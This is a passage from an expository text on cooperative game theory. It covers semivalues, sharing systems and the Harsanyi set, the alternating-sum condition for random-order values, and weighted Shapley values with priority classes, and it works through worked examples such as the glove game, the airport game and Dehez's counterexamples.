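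The extra quarter follows from the flows. With three players, every pipe carries ¼, so a single player receives ¼ and passes on ½, a pair receives ½ and passes on ¼, and the full group receives ¾. The total of the payoffs is the sum, over all coalitions, of each coalition's worth times its net inflow (inflow minus outflow). In the glove game, the pairs {1, 2} and {1, 3} each add ¼ and the full group adds ¾, for a total of 5/4.

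The total can be much further from the amount to be divided. If 101 voters decide by simple majority, each has a Banzhaf value of about 0.08, so their values add up to about 8, although there is only 1 to divide. Weber's objection is that each player believes he will join when about half of the others are present, and they cannot all be in the middle. The usual remedy is to divide each payoff by the total, which gives (3/5, 1/5, 1/5) in the glove game. Weber compared this to adding apples and oranges, because the total combines the beliefs of different people.

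His example shows the damage. Three large shareholders have 40, 30 and 20 percent of the votes, a great many small ones share the other 10 percent, and a motion needs 55 percent. In the limit, as the number of small shareholders grows:

| Votes of shareholder 1 | Rescaled Banzhaf values of the large shareholders |
|---|---|
| Slightly more than 40% | (3/5, 1/5, 1/5) |
| Exactly 40% | (0, 0, 0) |
| Slightly less than 40% | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |

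Shareholder 1 gains votes only from the small shareholders and loses votes only to them. If he has exactly 40 percent, he can gain power by giving some votes away, because shareholders 2 and 3 and half of the small ones then have exactly 55 percent. In that case each small shareholder thinks he has a fair chance of casting the deciding vote. With k small shareholders, the sum of these chances grows like √k and far exceeds the chances of the three large shareholders. When the total is no longer exactly 55 percent, almost all of the small shareholders' chances disappear.

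At exactly 40 percent, the Shapley value tends to (0.375, 0.25, 0.25), leaving 0.125 for the small shareholders, and a slight change in votes changes it only slightly. Weber concluded that only the Shapley–Shubik index should measure power in weighted voting. His example is strong evidence against rescaled semivalues, but it does not apply to a semivalue that one person uses to judge his own position and never adds to anyone else's. In machine learning, where the players are data points or model inputs, *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* cites experiments in which weighted Banzhaf and Beta Shapley values often did better than the Shapley value on later tasks. This is a reason to doubt that efficiency matters there.

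### What semivalues cannot distinguish

Since a semivalue pays m_t to each member of T in u_T, player i's payoff in any game is

φ_i(v) = Σ m_t · L_i(t), summed over all sizes t,

where L_i(t) is the sum of the dividends of all coalitions of size t that contain him. Different semivalues have different numbers m_t, but they all depend on the game only through the totals L_i(t). Fried (2026), in *What Semivalues Cannot See*, proved that the family as a whole reveals exactly these totals and nothing more. There are n² − n + 1 independent ones, or 91 for ten players, the same number that Kiang obtained from the worths.

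When the four-player firm changes partners, from u_12 + u_34 to u_13 + u_24, no player's totals change, so this is an example of the smallest kind of blindness. This cannot happen with three players, because if each player's two pair dividends add up to zero, all three pair dividends must be zero.

Fried calls a game blind if every semivalue gives every player zero. Apart from the game in which every coalition is worth zero, blind games are never superadditive or monotone and always have empty cores. In a blind game, single players are worth zero, and the worths of all coalitions of any one size add up to zero. A superadditive or monotone game with these properties has no negative worths, so all its worths are zero.

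Different convex games can also have the same semivalues, because adding a blind game to a convex game can leave it convex. For example, let a coalition of s players be worth s², and add ε(u_12 + u_34 − u_13 − u_24). For any ε between 0 and 2, the new game is still convex and all semivalues are unchanged. Four players can therefore change how much value each pair creates without changing anyone's payoff, but three players cannot.

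How often this matters in practice is less certain. Fried listed all 7,579 voting games with five players and found 2,524 that agree with some other game on every semivalue. None of the 2,524 is a weighted majority game, although 3,285 of the 7,579 games are, and he conjectures that weighted majority games can always be identified from their semivalues. He also measured how much of a game lies in the part that semivalues detect. This share was 0.95 for a market with five left and five right gloves and 0.09 for a random ten-player game. The contrast depends on what he measures, because the random game's share is 0.64 when he uses dividends instead of worths.

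Fried attributes this loss of information to equal treatment. Without that requirement, a family of values can determine the whole game. The marginal vectors of all orders do so, because when an order starts with the members of S, those members' payoffs add up to v(S). He proves that the weighted Shapley values with positive weights are enough by themselves.

### An attempt to do without linearity

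Young's theorem replaced additivity with marginality, the condition that a player's payoff depends only on his own marginal contributions. Khmelnitskaya (1999), in *Marginalist and efficient values for TU games*, did the same for random-order values. She proved that, with at least three players, random-order values are the only values that satisfy marginality, efficiency, the null-player axiom and monotonicity. Monotonicity here means that a player's payoff never falls when coalitions that contain him become worth more and all others stay the same. In a second version of the theorem, the null-player axiom is replaced by covariance, which requires payoffs to change accordingly when the unit of payment changes or a player receives a fixed extra income in every coalition.

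Random-order values do have all these properties, but so do some other rules. Take three players and split every dividend equally except Δ_12. If Δ_12 is positive, player 1 gets two-thirds of it and player 2 one-third. If it is negative, player 1 bears one-third and player 2 two-thirds. The rule is efficient because it hands out every dividend in full, and null players get nothing because their dividends are zero. It satisfies marginality because

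Δ_12 = [v(12) − v(2)] − v(1) = [v(12) − v(1)] − v(2),

so each of the two players' own contributions determine it. When v(12) rises by 1, Δ_12 rises by 1 and Δ_123 falls by 1, so players 1 and 2 each gain at least 1/3 and lose 1/3. When v(1) rises by 1, player 1 gains at least 1 − 2/3 − 1/2 + 1/3 = 1/6. The other cases are similar, so the rule is monotonic. It is also covariant, because neither change affects the sign of Δ_12.

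But the rule is not linear. It assigns (5/6, 0, 1/6) in the glove game. If every worth in that game changes sign, linearity requires (−5/6, 0, −1/6), but the rule assigns (−1/2, −1/3, −1/6). The rule is therefore not a random-order value, and neither version of the theorem holds as stated.

The gap is in a step of the proof that chooses two players' lists of contributions independently and lets a third player make up the difference. The lists can't be chosen independently, because in any game those of players 1 and 2 must agree on Δ_12. Khmelnitskaya knew that two-player games cause trouble and excluded them. Her two-player counterexample gives player 1 the smaller of his two possible contributions and player 2 the larger of his, so player 2 gets all of a positive Δ_12 and player 1 bears all of a negative one. The three-player rule is a milder version of the same idea. In Young's theorem,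 symmetry excludes such rules because it forces players 1 and 2 to share Δ_12 equally whatever its sign. Weber's theorem has no symmetry axiom, but linearity keeps the shares from depending on the sign or size of the dividend.

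## Rules for sharing dividends and which of them come from random orders

Every random-order value splits each coalition's dividend in proportions that are the same in all games, but many ways of fixing the proportions match no distribution over arrival orders. In the glove game, for example, player 1 could take all of the two pairs' dividends and leave players 2 and 3 to split the full group's negative dividend equally. The payoffs would be (2, −1/2, −1/2), but every order of arrival gives each player in this game between 0 and 1.

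### Sharing systems

A sharing system gives every member i of every non-empty coalition T a share λ_i(T) of the coalition's dividend. The shares are non-negative, the shares within a coalition add up to 1, and they do not depend on the game. Player i's payoff is

φ_i(v) = Σ λ_i(T) · Δ_T, summed over all T that contain i.

The dividends add up to v(N) and the rule shares out each one in full, so the payoffs also add up to v(N). Equal shares give the Shapley value, and shares proportional to fixed player weights give the weighted Shapley values. In u_T, each player's payoff is their share of T's dividend, so different sharing systems give different values.

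In general, the ratio between two players' shares can change from one coalition to the next. Dehez sees a use for this freedom in law, when several people harm the same victim one after another. Suppose three drivers cause damage of 600, then a further 300, then a further 900, and each later accident could happen only because of the earlier ones. The game is 600u_1 + 300u_12 + 900u_123. A judge might blame driver 1 twice as much as driver 2 for the 300, but driver 2 twice as much as driver 1 for the 900, and split the 900 into 150, 300 and 450. The drivers then pay 950, 400 and 450. Fixed weights could not produce this judgment, because they would keep the ratio between drivers 1 and 2 the same for the 300 and the 900.

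Hammer, Peled and Sorensen studied these payoffs in the 1970s, and Vasil'ev studied them independently, publishing in Russian. The set of all payoff lists that sharing systems produce in a game is called the selectope or the Harsanyi set. Derks, Haller and Peters, unaware of Vasil'ev's work, made it better known in 2000. *On Harsanyi Payoff Vectors and the Weber Set* (Derks, van der Laan and Vasil'ev, 2002) presented Vasil'ev's results from the late 1970s in a more general setting.

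### From arrival orders to shares

In any single arrival order, the last member of a coalition T to arrive receives the whole dividend Δ_T. Player i's expected share of Δ_T under a random order is therefore the probability that i arrives last among the members of T.

In the earlier example with the distant trader, the orders 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2 and 2, 1, 3 and 2, 3, 1 have probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. The shares are:

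| Coalition | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| 13 | 0.2 | – | 0.8 |
| 23 | – | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 123 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

In the glove game, player 1 gets 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.5, player 2 gets 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and player 3 gets 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. These payoffs equal the players' expected marginal contributions.

### The alternating-sum condition

The table also shows how to recognise shares that come from random orders. Player 3's share of Δ_13 is 0.8, the probability that player 1 comes before him, whether or not player 2 does too. His share of Δ_123 is 0.7, the probability that both come before him. The difference of 0.1 is the probability that he arrives when only player 1 is there.

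Let q_i(T) be the probability that player i's arrival completes exactly T, so that the other members of T come before him and everyone else comes after. To find it from the shares, start with λ_i(T), the probability that the other members of T come before him. For each outsider, subtract the probability that this outsider comes before him as well. This subtracts the cases with two outsiders twice, so add them back once, and so on:

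q_i(T) = Σ (−1)^(s−t) λ_i(S), summed over all S that contain T,

where s and t are the sizes of S and T. A sharing system comes from random orders if and only if none of these alternating sums is negative. Dehez credits the condition to Vasil'ev in 1988 and to Derks, van der Laan and Vasilev (2006), in *Characterizations of the random order values by Harsanyi payoff vectors*, who call such sharing systems "strong monotonic".

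If the shares come from random orders, the sums are probabilities and cannot be negative. For the converse, suppose that none of them is negative. Möbius inversion, which recovers dividends from worths, also works from larger coalitions down to smaller ones and gives

λ_i(S) = Σ q_i(T), summed over all T that contain S.

When S is player i alone, his share is 1, so the numbers q_i(T) add up to 1. Substituting this formula into his payoff multiplies each q_i(T) by the sum of the dividends of all coalitions inside T that contain him. That sum is his marginal contribution to T \ i, so

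φ_i(v) = Σ q_i(T) · [v(T) − v(T \ i)], summed over all T that contain i.

Each player's payoff is an expected marginal contribution, so φ is a probabilistic value. The value φ is also efficient, and by Weber's theorem every efficient probabilistic value comes from a distribution over orders.

Derks and colleagues also show that these sharing systems, like the balanced flows, are all mixtures of the ones that belong to single orders.

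The alternating sums also have a meaning without arrival orders. In the game where T is worth 1 and every other coalition is worth 0, the dividend of each S that contains T is (−1)^(s−t) and all other dividends are zero, so player i's payoff is the alternating sum q_i(T). The condition therefore requires that raising a coalition's worth, with all other worths fixed, never lowers a member's payoff.

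The sharing system that pays (2, −1/2, −1/2) in the glove game fails this test. The game u_13 is the same as the glove game except that players 1 and 2 cannot earn anything together. Player 2 gets 0 in u_13 and −1/2 in the glove game, so being able to trade with player 1 lowers his payoff. The alternating sum for player 2 and the coalition {1, 2} is λ_2(12) − λ_2(123) = 0 − 1/2 = −1/2.

### Choosing from a menu

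Economists use the same condition in the theory of consumer choice. In a random-utility model, a person's ranking of all the alternatives is random, and the person chooses the highest-ranked item on any menu. The probability of choosing tea from a menu is the probability that tea ranks above everything else on it. If the players are the alternatives, the coalitions are the menus, and a later arrival means a higher rank, then λ_i(T) is the probability of choosing i from the menu T.

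Such a model can account for a set of choice probabilities if and only if no Block–Marschak polynomial is negative, as Billot and Thisse (2005) explain in *Stochastic Rationality and Möbius Inverse*. These polynomials are the alternating sums q_i(T). In choice terms, q_i(T) is the probability that a person prefers i to everything else on the menu T but prefers everything off the menu to i.

Billot and Thisse (2002), in *How to share when context matters*, applied this theory to dividends. They showed that a sharing system gives a random-order value if and only if it is "stochastically rationalizable", meaning that the shares equal the choice probabilities produced by some random ranking of the players. The system gives a weighted Shapley value if and only if the shares satisfy R. Duncan Luce's choice axiom, under which choice probabilities are proportional to fixed weights.

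### Shares that never rise

A simpler condition is that a player's share never rises as the coalition grows:

λ_i(S) ≥ λ_i(T) whenever S is contained in T.

Shares are monotone if adding players to a group never increases the fraction of the dividend that an existing member receives. All shares that come from random orders are monotone, because a player who arrives last in a large group also arrives last in any smaller group within it that includes him. In the theory of choice, the condition means that adding options to a menu never makes anyone more likely to choose an option that was already there.

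With three players, monotone shares always come from random orders. Player 1's alternating sum is λ_1(123) for the full group and λ_1(12) − λ_1(123) for the pair {1, 2}, and neither is negative if the shares are monotone. The same is true for the pair {1, 3}. For player 1 alone, the sum is 1 − λ_1(12) − λ_1(13) + λ_1(123). Since the shares within each coalition add up to 1, this equals

[λ_2(12) − λ_2(123)] + [λ_3(13) − λ_3(123)],

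and neither bracket is negative.

Few sharing systems are monotone, even with three players. Let c_1, c_2 and c_3 be the shares of Δ_123. In a monotone system, player 1's share of Δ_12 lies between c_1 and 1 − c_2, an interval of length c_3. The corresponding intervals for Δ_13 and Δ_23 have lengths c_2 and c_1. If all the shares are drawn uniformly at random, the probability that the system is monotone is the average of c_1c_2c_3, which is 1/60.

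With four players, monotone shares need not come from random orders. Dehez's counterexample is the game v(S) = |S| − 1, which is the ladder game with a fourth neighbour. Its dividends are 1 for each pair, −1 for each trio and 1 for the full group. Dehez splits them as follows:

| Coalition | Dividend | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | – |
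| 13 | 1 | 0.4 | – | 0.6 | – |
| 14 | 1 | 0.3 | – | – | 0.7 |
| 23 | 1 | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| 24 | 1 | – | 0.3 | – | 0.7 |
| 34 | 1 | – | – | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 123 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | – |
| 124 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | – | 0.4 |
| 134 | −1 | 0.3 | – | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 234 | −1 | – | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 1234 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Payoff | 3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

No share rises when a coalition gains a member. But a neighbour adds nothing to the empty coalition and 1 to any other, so no arrival order pays anyone more than 1, and player 4 gets 1.1. A random-order value would pay each player 1 minus the probability that he arrives first. For player 4, this probability would have to be −0.1, which is his alternating sum for the coalition {4}:

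1 − (0.7 + 0.7 + 0.7) + (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.6) − 0.4 = −0.1.

The contradiction comes from player 1's shares, which are 0.3 of the dividend in each of the coalitions {1, 4}, {1, 2, 4} and {1, 3, 4}. If these were probabilities of arriving last, he would arrive after player 4 with probability 0.3, and whenever he did, he would also arrive after players 2 and 3. He would then be last of all four with probability 0.3, but his share of Δ_1234 is only 0.2. Monotonicity does not rule this out because it compares only two coalitions at a time.

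In the 2005 journal version of their article, Billot and Thisse claimed that monotone shares produce exactly the core if and only if the game is convex. Dehez showed in 2015 that this is true only for three players. The four-player ladder game is convex, but monotone shares can give players 1, 2 and 3 a total of 1.9 when they could save 2 without player 4, so the resulting division is outside the core.

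Monotone shares don't always give each player at least what he can earn alone. Dehez proved that they do in superadditive games with three players and in convex games with four. He also found a superadditive but non-convex game with four players in which some monotone shares give one player −0.45, although no player's worth alone is negative.

With five players, convexity no longer guarantees that each player gets at least what he earns alone. In Dehez's example, each player alone is worth 0 and every pair is worth 1. Trios are worth 2 with player 1 and 3 without him, groups of four are worth 4 with him and 5 without him, and all five players are worth 6. Player 1 thus adds 1 to every non-empty coalition. Suppose he has a tenth of the dividend in each pair and trio and nothing in larger groups. His four pairs have dividends of 1 and his six trios have dividends of −1, so he gets 0.4 − 0.6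 = −0.2. He has to pay 0.2 to take part, even though every group he joins gains 1. The alternating-sum condition rules this out, because in a superadditive game no marginal contribution is less than what the player earns alone.

Dehez returned to the article in *Comment on "How to share when context matters"* (2026), a five-page note that compares it with earlier and later work on dividends and lists its shortcomings and errors.

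### Vasil'ev's axioms

Billot and Thisse also gave efficiency, the null-player axiom and additivity as axioms for their values. Dehez noted in 2015 that these axioms admit far more than the sharing systems, because they allow negative shares. An earlier example put a weight of 2 on the order 1, 2, 3 and −1 on the order 2, 1, 3. Its value satisfies all three axioms, but gives player 2 a share of 2Δ_12 and player 1 a share of −Δ_12.

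Vasil'ev had supplied the missing condition in 1975. It is a weak form of positivity, which requires that no player get a negative amount in a positive game, meaning one without negative dividends. A value comes from a sharing system if and only if it satisfies this condition, efficiency, the null-player axiom and additivity.

Every sharing system has these properties. To prove the converse, we apply a value that satisfies the axioms to u_T. As in Shapley's uniqueness proof, players outside T get nothing and the members' payoffs add up to 1. Weak positivity makes these payoffs nonnegative, so they are shares. The payoffs in c·u_T are proportional to c for every number c, by the same argument as in Weber's theorem with weak positivity in place of positivity. Adding up the payoffs in the games Δ_T·u_T then gives the formula for the sharing system. Vasil'ev also required that multiplying a game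 by a number multiply the payoffs by the same number, but Dehez points out that additivity is enough.

Dehez states the theorem for the whole set of payoff lists instead of for single values, and claims that only the Harsanyi set satisfies the axioms. The claim is false in that form, because a solution that assigns each game only its Shapley value also satisfies the axioms.

Besner (2019), in *Parallel axiomatizations of weighted and multiweighted Shapley values, random order values*, lines up several such theorems that differ in only one axiom:

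| Axiom added to efficiency, the null-player axiom and additivity | Values that satisfy all four |
|---|---|
| Multiplying a game by a number multiplies the payoffs by it | Fixed shares that add up to 1 but may be negative |
| No negative payoffs in positive games | Sharing systems |
| No negative payoffs in monotone games | Random-order values |

The glove game is monotone but not positive, so Vasil'ev's axiom permits the payoffs (2, −1/2, −1/2) and Weber's forbids them. The choice between accepting all sharing systems and accepting only those from random orders therefore depends on whether players 2 and 3 may lose money in a market where no player's arrival lowers a coalition's worth. They seem to have little reason to take part on those terms.

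Besner also looked for axioms that do not require additivity. One says that if every coalition containing T gains the same amount, so that only the dividend of T rises, the members of T must not lose and the other players' payoffs must not change. All sharing systems satisfy this axiom. Besner wrongly treats it as equivalent to another, under which a player must not lose if his contribution to one coalition rises and his other contributions stay the same. When only player i's contribution to T \ i rises, by 1, a sharing system changes his payoff by q_i(T), so the second axiom requires q_i(T) ≥ 0. This is the alternating-sum condition again, and only random-order values satisfy it. For example, when the game changes from u_13 to the glove game, player 2's contribution to {1} rises and his other contributions stay the same, but he loses half a dollar.

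*Value dividends, the Harsanyi set and extensions, and the proportional Harsanyi payoff* (Besner 2019) gives a counterpart of Myerson's balanced contributions condition for any given sharing system. A player's "value dividend" in a coalition is his payoff there minus his value dividends in the smaller coalitions containing him. In the glove game, the Shapley value pays player 1 a half in each of his two pairs and 2/3 in the full group, so his value dividend in the full group is 2/3 − 1/2 − 1/2 = −1/3. The value with the given shares is the only efficient value whose value dividends in every coalition are proportional to the members' shares. If the shares are equal, this proportionality condition is equivalent to Myerson's.

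### Shares that depend on the game

The proportional Shapley value splits each dividend in proportion to what the members earn alone:

φ_i(v) = Σ [v(i)/Σ v(j)] · Δ_T, summed over all T that contain i,

where the inner sum runs over the members j of T. Besner traces the rule to Gangolly in 1981. It requires the worths of single players to be all positive or all negative, so it does not apply to the glove game, where they are zero.

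*The proportional Shapley value and an application* (Béal, Ferrières and colleagues, 2016) applies the rule to a model of farming by Shapley and Shubik. A group of farmers produces more with more workers, and its output is proportional to its land for a given number of workers. Suppose three farmers own 1, 2 and 3 acres, and all six acres would yield 6 with one worker, 10 with two and 12 with three. Alone, the farmers produce 1, 2 and 3. Together they produce 12, which the proportional Shapley value divides into 2, 4 and 6, or 2 per acre. The Shapley value gives them 2⅔, 4 and 5⅓.

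Every farmer receives the same payoff per acre in this model. Each dividend equals the coalition's land times a number that depends only on how many farmers it has. Since the farmers' stand-alone outputs are proportional to their land, the rule pays each farmer in the coalition that number per acre.

Fixed weights of 1, 2 and 3 would also give the farmers 2, 4 and 6. But if farmer 3 sells an acre to farmer 1, each farmer owns two acres. The proportional rule then gives each of them 4, while the fixed weights give them about 3.2, 4.2 and 4.6, even though their positions are identical. Béal and colleagues use this kind of case to argue for weights that come from the game itself.

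A rule that shares dividends in proportion to what each player earns alone is not additive. Suppose that two partners earn 1 each alone and 4 together, so each gets 2. If partner 1 then receives a private income of 2, he earns 3 alone and they earn 6 together. Their gain from cooperation is still 2, but partner 1 now takes three-quarters of it, so he gets 4½ and partner 2 gets 1½. Partner 2 loses ½ although his marginal contributions are the same as before, so the rule also violates marginality. Under any fixed sharing system, the private income would go to partner 1 and leave partner 2's payoff unchanged.

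Béal and colleagues give two sets of axioms, one for the Shapley value and one for the proportional version, that differ only in how two players divide what they earn together. Both sets include weaker forms of linearity and of Hart and Mas-Colell's consistency. The Shapley value follows if two players split their gain equally, and the proportional version if they split it in proportion to what each earns alone. Equal splitting seems natural if the stand-alone incomes have nothing to do with the joint project, as with partner 1's private income. Proportional splitting makes more sense if those incomes measure what each player brings to the project, as with the farmers' land.

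### Explaining model predictions

Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, propose using random-order values and sharing systems to explain machine-learning predictions. The players are the model's inputs, v(N) is the prediction, and the analyst chooses the order distribution or the shares to suit the purpose. They think that efficiency is the only axiom that matters here, because it makes the credits add up to the prediction, and that the choice of v matters more than the choice of shares.

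Efficiency alone is a weak guide to choosing shares, because equal division also satisfies it. If the shares fail the alternating-sum condition, an input could get negative credit even though adding it never lowers the model's output, as happens to player 1 in Dehez's five-player game.

Their main example of a successful alternative also lies outside both families. A model adds two inputs and ignores a third, which has a correlation of 0.8 with the first. The Shapley value credits the unused input with 16% of the variance in the model's output, while a method based on Ortmann's "proportional value" gives it nothing. Ortmann's rule is not linear, so no distribution over orders or fixed sharing system can reproduce it in all games.

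## Weighted Shapley values and precedence among players

A sharing system for ten players requires choosing 4,097 shares, because it can split every coalition's dividend differently. Weighted Shapley values require only one positive weight per player and split each dividend in proportion to the members' weights. Shapley introduced them in his 1953 doctoral thesis for games whose players differ in ways that v does not capture, such as bargaining ability. Kalai and Samet (1987), in *On Weighted Shapley Values*, give two other examples of such differences: a partner whose part in a joint project takes more effort, and a player who represents a larger group of people.

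### From weights to arrival orders

Let w_i be player i's weight and w(T) the total weight of the members of T. Then

φ_i(v) = Σ [w_i/w(T)] · Δ_T, summed over all T that contain i.

Equal weights give the Shapley value. With weights (1, 2, 1) in the glove game, player 2 gets two-thirds of the dividend Δ_12 = 1 and half of the dividend Δ_123 = −1, which leaves him 1/6. The payoffs are (7/12, 1/6, 1/4). Doubling his weight doesn't change his payoff, because his larger share of Δ_12 is offset by his larger share of the negative dividend.

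Weighted Shapley values are random-order values, and the matching distribution starts from the last arrival. Player i comes last with probability w_i/w(N). Among the players who remain, one comes next to last with probability proportional to his weight, and so on back to the front. The order i₁, i₂, …, iₙ therefore has the probability

Π w_(i_k)/(w_(i_1) + … + w_(i_k)), multiplied over k from 1 to n.

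With weights (1, 2, 1), the order 1, 2, 3 has probability 1/4 · 2/3 = 1/6.

This procedure gives the formula because the first member of T it picks is the last of T to arrive. All members of T are still available at that pick, so it falls on player i with probability w_i/w(T), however many outsiders already have places. Each member's expected share of Δ_T is therefore his share of T's total weight.

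Dehez derives the same probabilities from a draw of tickets. Each player's number of tickets equals his weight, and he arrives when his last ticket is drawn, so a player with many tickets tends to arrive late. With weights (1, 2, 3) there are 60 possible sequences of tickets. The sequence 3, 2, 3, 3, 1, 2 produces the arrival order 3, 1, 2, because player 3's last ticket is drawn fourth, player 1's fifth and player 2's sixth.

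Weighted Shapley values can also be defined using random arrival times. Kalai and Samet extend a formula that Owen published in 1972, in which player i has arrived by time t with probability t^(w_i). A weight of 1 gives the uniform arrival times of the ordinary Shapley value. A player with weight 10 arrives at time 10/11 on average.

### Priority classes

A player with weight zero gets no share of the dividend of any coalition that includes a player with positive weight. If two players both have weight zero, the formula for splitting their pair's dividend is undefined, because it divides zero by zero. Letting their weights shrink towards zero doesn't give a unique split, because the limit depends on how fast each weight shrinks relative to the other. If player 1's weight is ε and player 2's is ε², player 1 gets the whole dividend in the limit.

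Kalai and Samet rank the players in priority classes and give each player a positive weight. A coalition's dividend goes to its highest-ranking members, in proportion to their weights. In the random order, everyone in a lower class arrives before anyone in a higher class, and the weights determine the probability of each order within a class. Every such value is a limit of weighted values in which all players belong to a single class.

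If player 1 has priority over both others in the glove game, he always arrives last and gets the whole dollar. If players 2 and 3 have priority over him, he arrives first, and the dollar goes to whoever comes second. In that case, if players 2 and 3 have weights 3 and 1, player 2 comes last with probability 3/4, so he gets 1/4 of the dollar and player 3 gets 3/4. If every priority class has only one player, only one arrival order is possible, and the value is the marginal vector of that order.

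### Partnership consistency

A coalition P is a partnership if its members add nothing to any group of outsiders until all of them have joined:

v(R ∪ T) = v(R) for every T ⊂ P with T ≠ P and every R ⊆ N \ P.

Suppose two people, a and b, own player 2's glove together and can sell it only if both agree. They are partners, since neither is any use to player 1 without the other. Partnership consistency requires

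φ_i(v) = φ_i(φ_P(v) · u_P) for every member i of P,

where φ_P(v) is the total payoff of the partners. They must split this total as they would if it were the worth of a unanimity game among themselves. The Shapley value pays a and b 1/12 each, which is how it would divide 1/6 between two people who need each other.

Kalai and Samet proved that a value satisfies efficiency, additivity, positivity, the null-player axiom and partnership consistency if and only if it is a weighted Shapley value for some weights and priority classes. By Weber's theorem, the first four axioms characterize the random-order values, and adding partnership consistency narrows these to the weighted Shapley values. The value in the distant-trader example violates partnership consistency because players 1 and 2 get 0.2 and 0.1 in u_123 but split u_12 equally.

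In the proof, the players with a positive payoff in u_N form the highest class, and their payoffs are their weights. Removing these players and repeating the step with the unanimity game on those who remain gives the next class, and so on until every player has a class and a weight. For any coalition T, let R be the set of players who remained just before the highest class represented in T was removed. The members of T are partners in u_R, so by consistency their payoffs in u_T are proportional to their payoffs in u_R, which are their weights if they belong to that class and zero otherwise. Efficiency fixes the total, and additivity and positivity extend the result to all games.

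A stronger form of positivity requires every player to get a strictly positive payoff in any monotone game without null players, which leaves only one class.

The axioms require an arbitrator to use some weights but do not determine which ones. Kalai and Samet suggest considering bargaining ability, patience or past experience. They also give an exact justification for weighting players by group size when each player stands for a group of people, all of whom must take part before the player counts as present. These weights give each group the sum of its members' Shapley values. With the co-owned glove, the four people's Shapley values are 7/12 for player 1, 1/12 for each co-owner and 1/4 for player 3. The co-owners together get 1/6, so these values match the payoffs from weights of (1, 2, 1) in the three-player game.

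### Revenue and cost

Suppose instead that either co-owner may sell the glove alone. The game is then the same as a market with one left glove and three right ones, so player 1 gets 3/4 and each of the others gets 1/12. The co-owners still have 1/6 between them, but player 3 has 1/12 instead of 1/4. Dividing the dividends with weights (1, 2, 1) no longer gives the right answer, but using the same weights to divide the dual unanimity games does. In these games, any one member of T can produce the dollar. The glove game is ū_1 + ū_23 − ū_123, so player 3 gets 1/3 from ū_23 and loses 1/4 from ū_123, which leaves 1/12.

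This second way of applying weights suits costs, because a facility costs the same whether one user comes or all of them do. In the airport game, the runway's three stretches cost 6, 4 and 5. Treat the small, medium and large aircraft as three players whose weights are their numbers of landings, 60, 30 and 10. The two methods give very different bills:

| Aircraft | Landings | Weights applied to the stretches | Weights applied to the dividends |
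|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60 | 3.60 | 0.46 |
| Medium | 30 | 4.80 | 2.30 |
| Large | 10 | 6.60 | 12.24 |

Applying the weights to the runway stretches gives the same charges as an equal split among all 100 landings. Applying them to the dividends instead puts the small aircraft late in the order, after others have paid for most of the runway, so their many landings lower their bill.

Kalai and Samet describe two families of values, one for sharing revenue and the other for sharing costs. The cost value of a game with given weights is the revenue value of its dual with the same weights. It also builds the random order in the opposite direction, picking the first arrival with probability proportional to weight, then the second, and so on. For cost games, the counterpart of partnership consistency concerns coalitions in which any one member adds as much as all of them together, like the two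 co-owners who can each sell the glove.

With two players, the two families contain the same values, since swapping the weights turns one into the other. With three or more players and a single priority class, they share only the Shapley value. Suppose we build orders from the front, giving players 1, 2 and 3 weights 1, 2 and 3. For any two players, the probability that one comes before the other is the same as if we had built orders from the back with the reciprocal weights 1, 1/2 and 1/3. For instance, player 1 comes after player 2 with probability 2/3 either way. But player 1 comes last with probability 7/12 when we build from the front and 6/11 when we build from the back.

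This characterises the Shapley value without assuming symmetry. For three or more players, it is the only value that satisfies efficiency, additivity, the stronger form of positivity, the null-player axiom, partnership consistency and its counterpart for costs. Anyone who wants unequal weights must therefore decide whether the game is about revenue or cost, which the ordinary Shapley value doesn't require.

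### When a larger weight lowers the payoff

Give player 2 the weight x in the glove game and the others a weight of 1 each. His payoff is

x/(1 + x) − x/(2 + x) = x/[(1 + x)(2 + x)],

which rises until x = √2 and then falls:

| Weight of player 2 | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.933 | 0.043 | 0.024 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| √2 | 0.621 | 0.172 | 0.207 |
| 2 | 0.583 | 0.167 | 0.250 |
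| 10 | 0.508 | 0.076 | 0.417 |

Player 2 earns the dollar only in the order 1, 2, 3. A larger weight makes him more likely to arrive after player 1, which helps him, but also more likely to arrive after player 3, which makes his glove redundant. With a large weight, he nearly always arrives last, and players 1 and 3 share the dollar almost equally.

Owen noticed in 1968 that a larger weight can reduce a player's payoff. *A Note on the Shapley Value* recommends reading the weights as "coefficients of slowness to reach decision", which fits the arrival orders. But Shapley had offered the weights as a way to represent bargaining ability, and a player shouldn't lose from being a stronger bargainer.

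Additivity is part of the reason. Since player 2 is null in u_13, any additive value that satisfies the null-player axiom pays him φ_2(u_12) − φ_2(u_123) in the glove game. This is how much his share of the partnership with player 1 would fall if they also needed player 3. The fall is small when his weight is large. With a weight of 10, he gets 0.909 of a dollar with one partner and 0.833 with two, so his payoff is 0.076.

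A larger weight can't lower a player's payoff in games without negative dividends among two or more players, because it only increases the player's share of gains. More generally, Dehez reports that Monderer, Samet and Shapley proved in 1992 that payoffs always rise with weights in convex games and only in those. In a convex game, such as the ladder game, a player never receives less by arriving later.

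Haeringer (1998), in *A New Weight Scheme for the Shapley Value*, proposed using the weights for positive dividends and their reciprocals for negative ones, so that a strong player takes more of a gain and bears less of a loss. A larger weight can then never lower a payoff. In the glove game, player 2's payoff is

x/(1 + x) − 1/(1 + 2x),

which is 0.167 when x = 1, 0.467 when x = 2 and 0.861 when x = 10.

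With this repair, players can lose money in monotone games. In Haeringer's example, single players are worth 0, players 1 and 2 together are worth 12, each of the other pairs is worth 6, and all three players are worth 12. With weights (1, 2, 3), his rule gives player 1 about −1.05, so player 1 would do better by staying out. The ordinary weighted Shapley value can't give a player a negative payoff in a monotone game, because it averages marginal contributions, which are never negative in such games.

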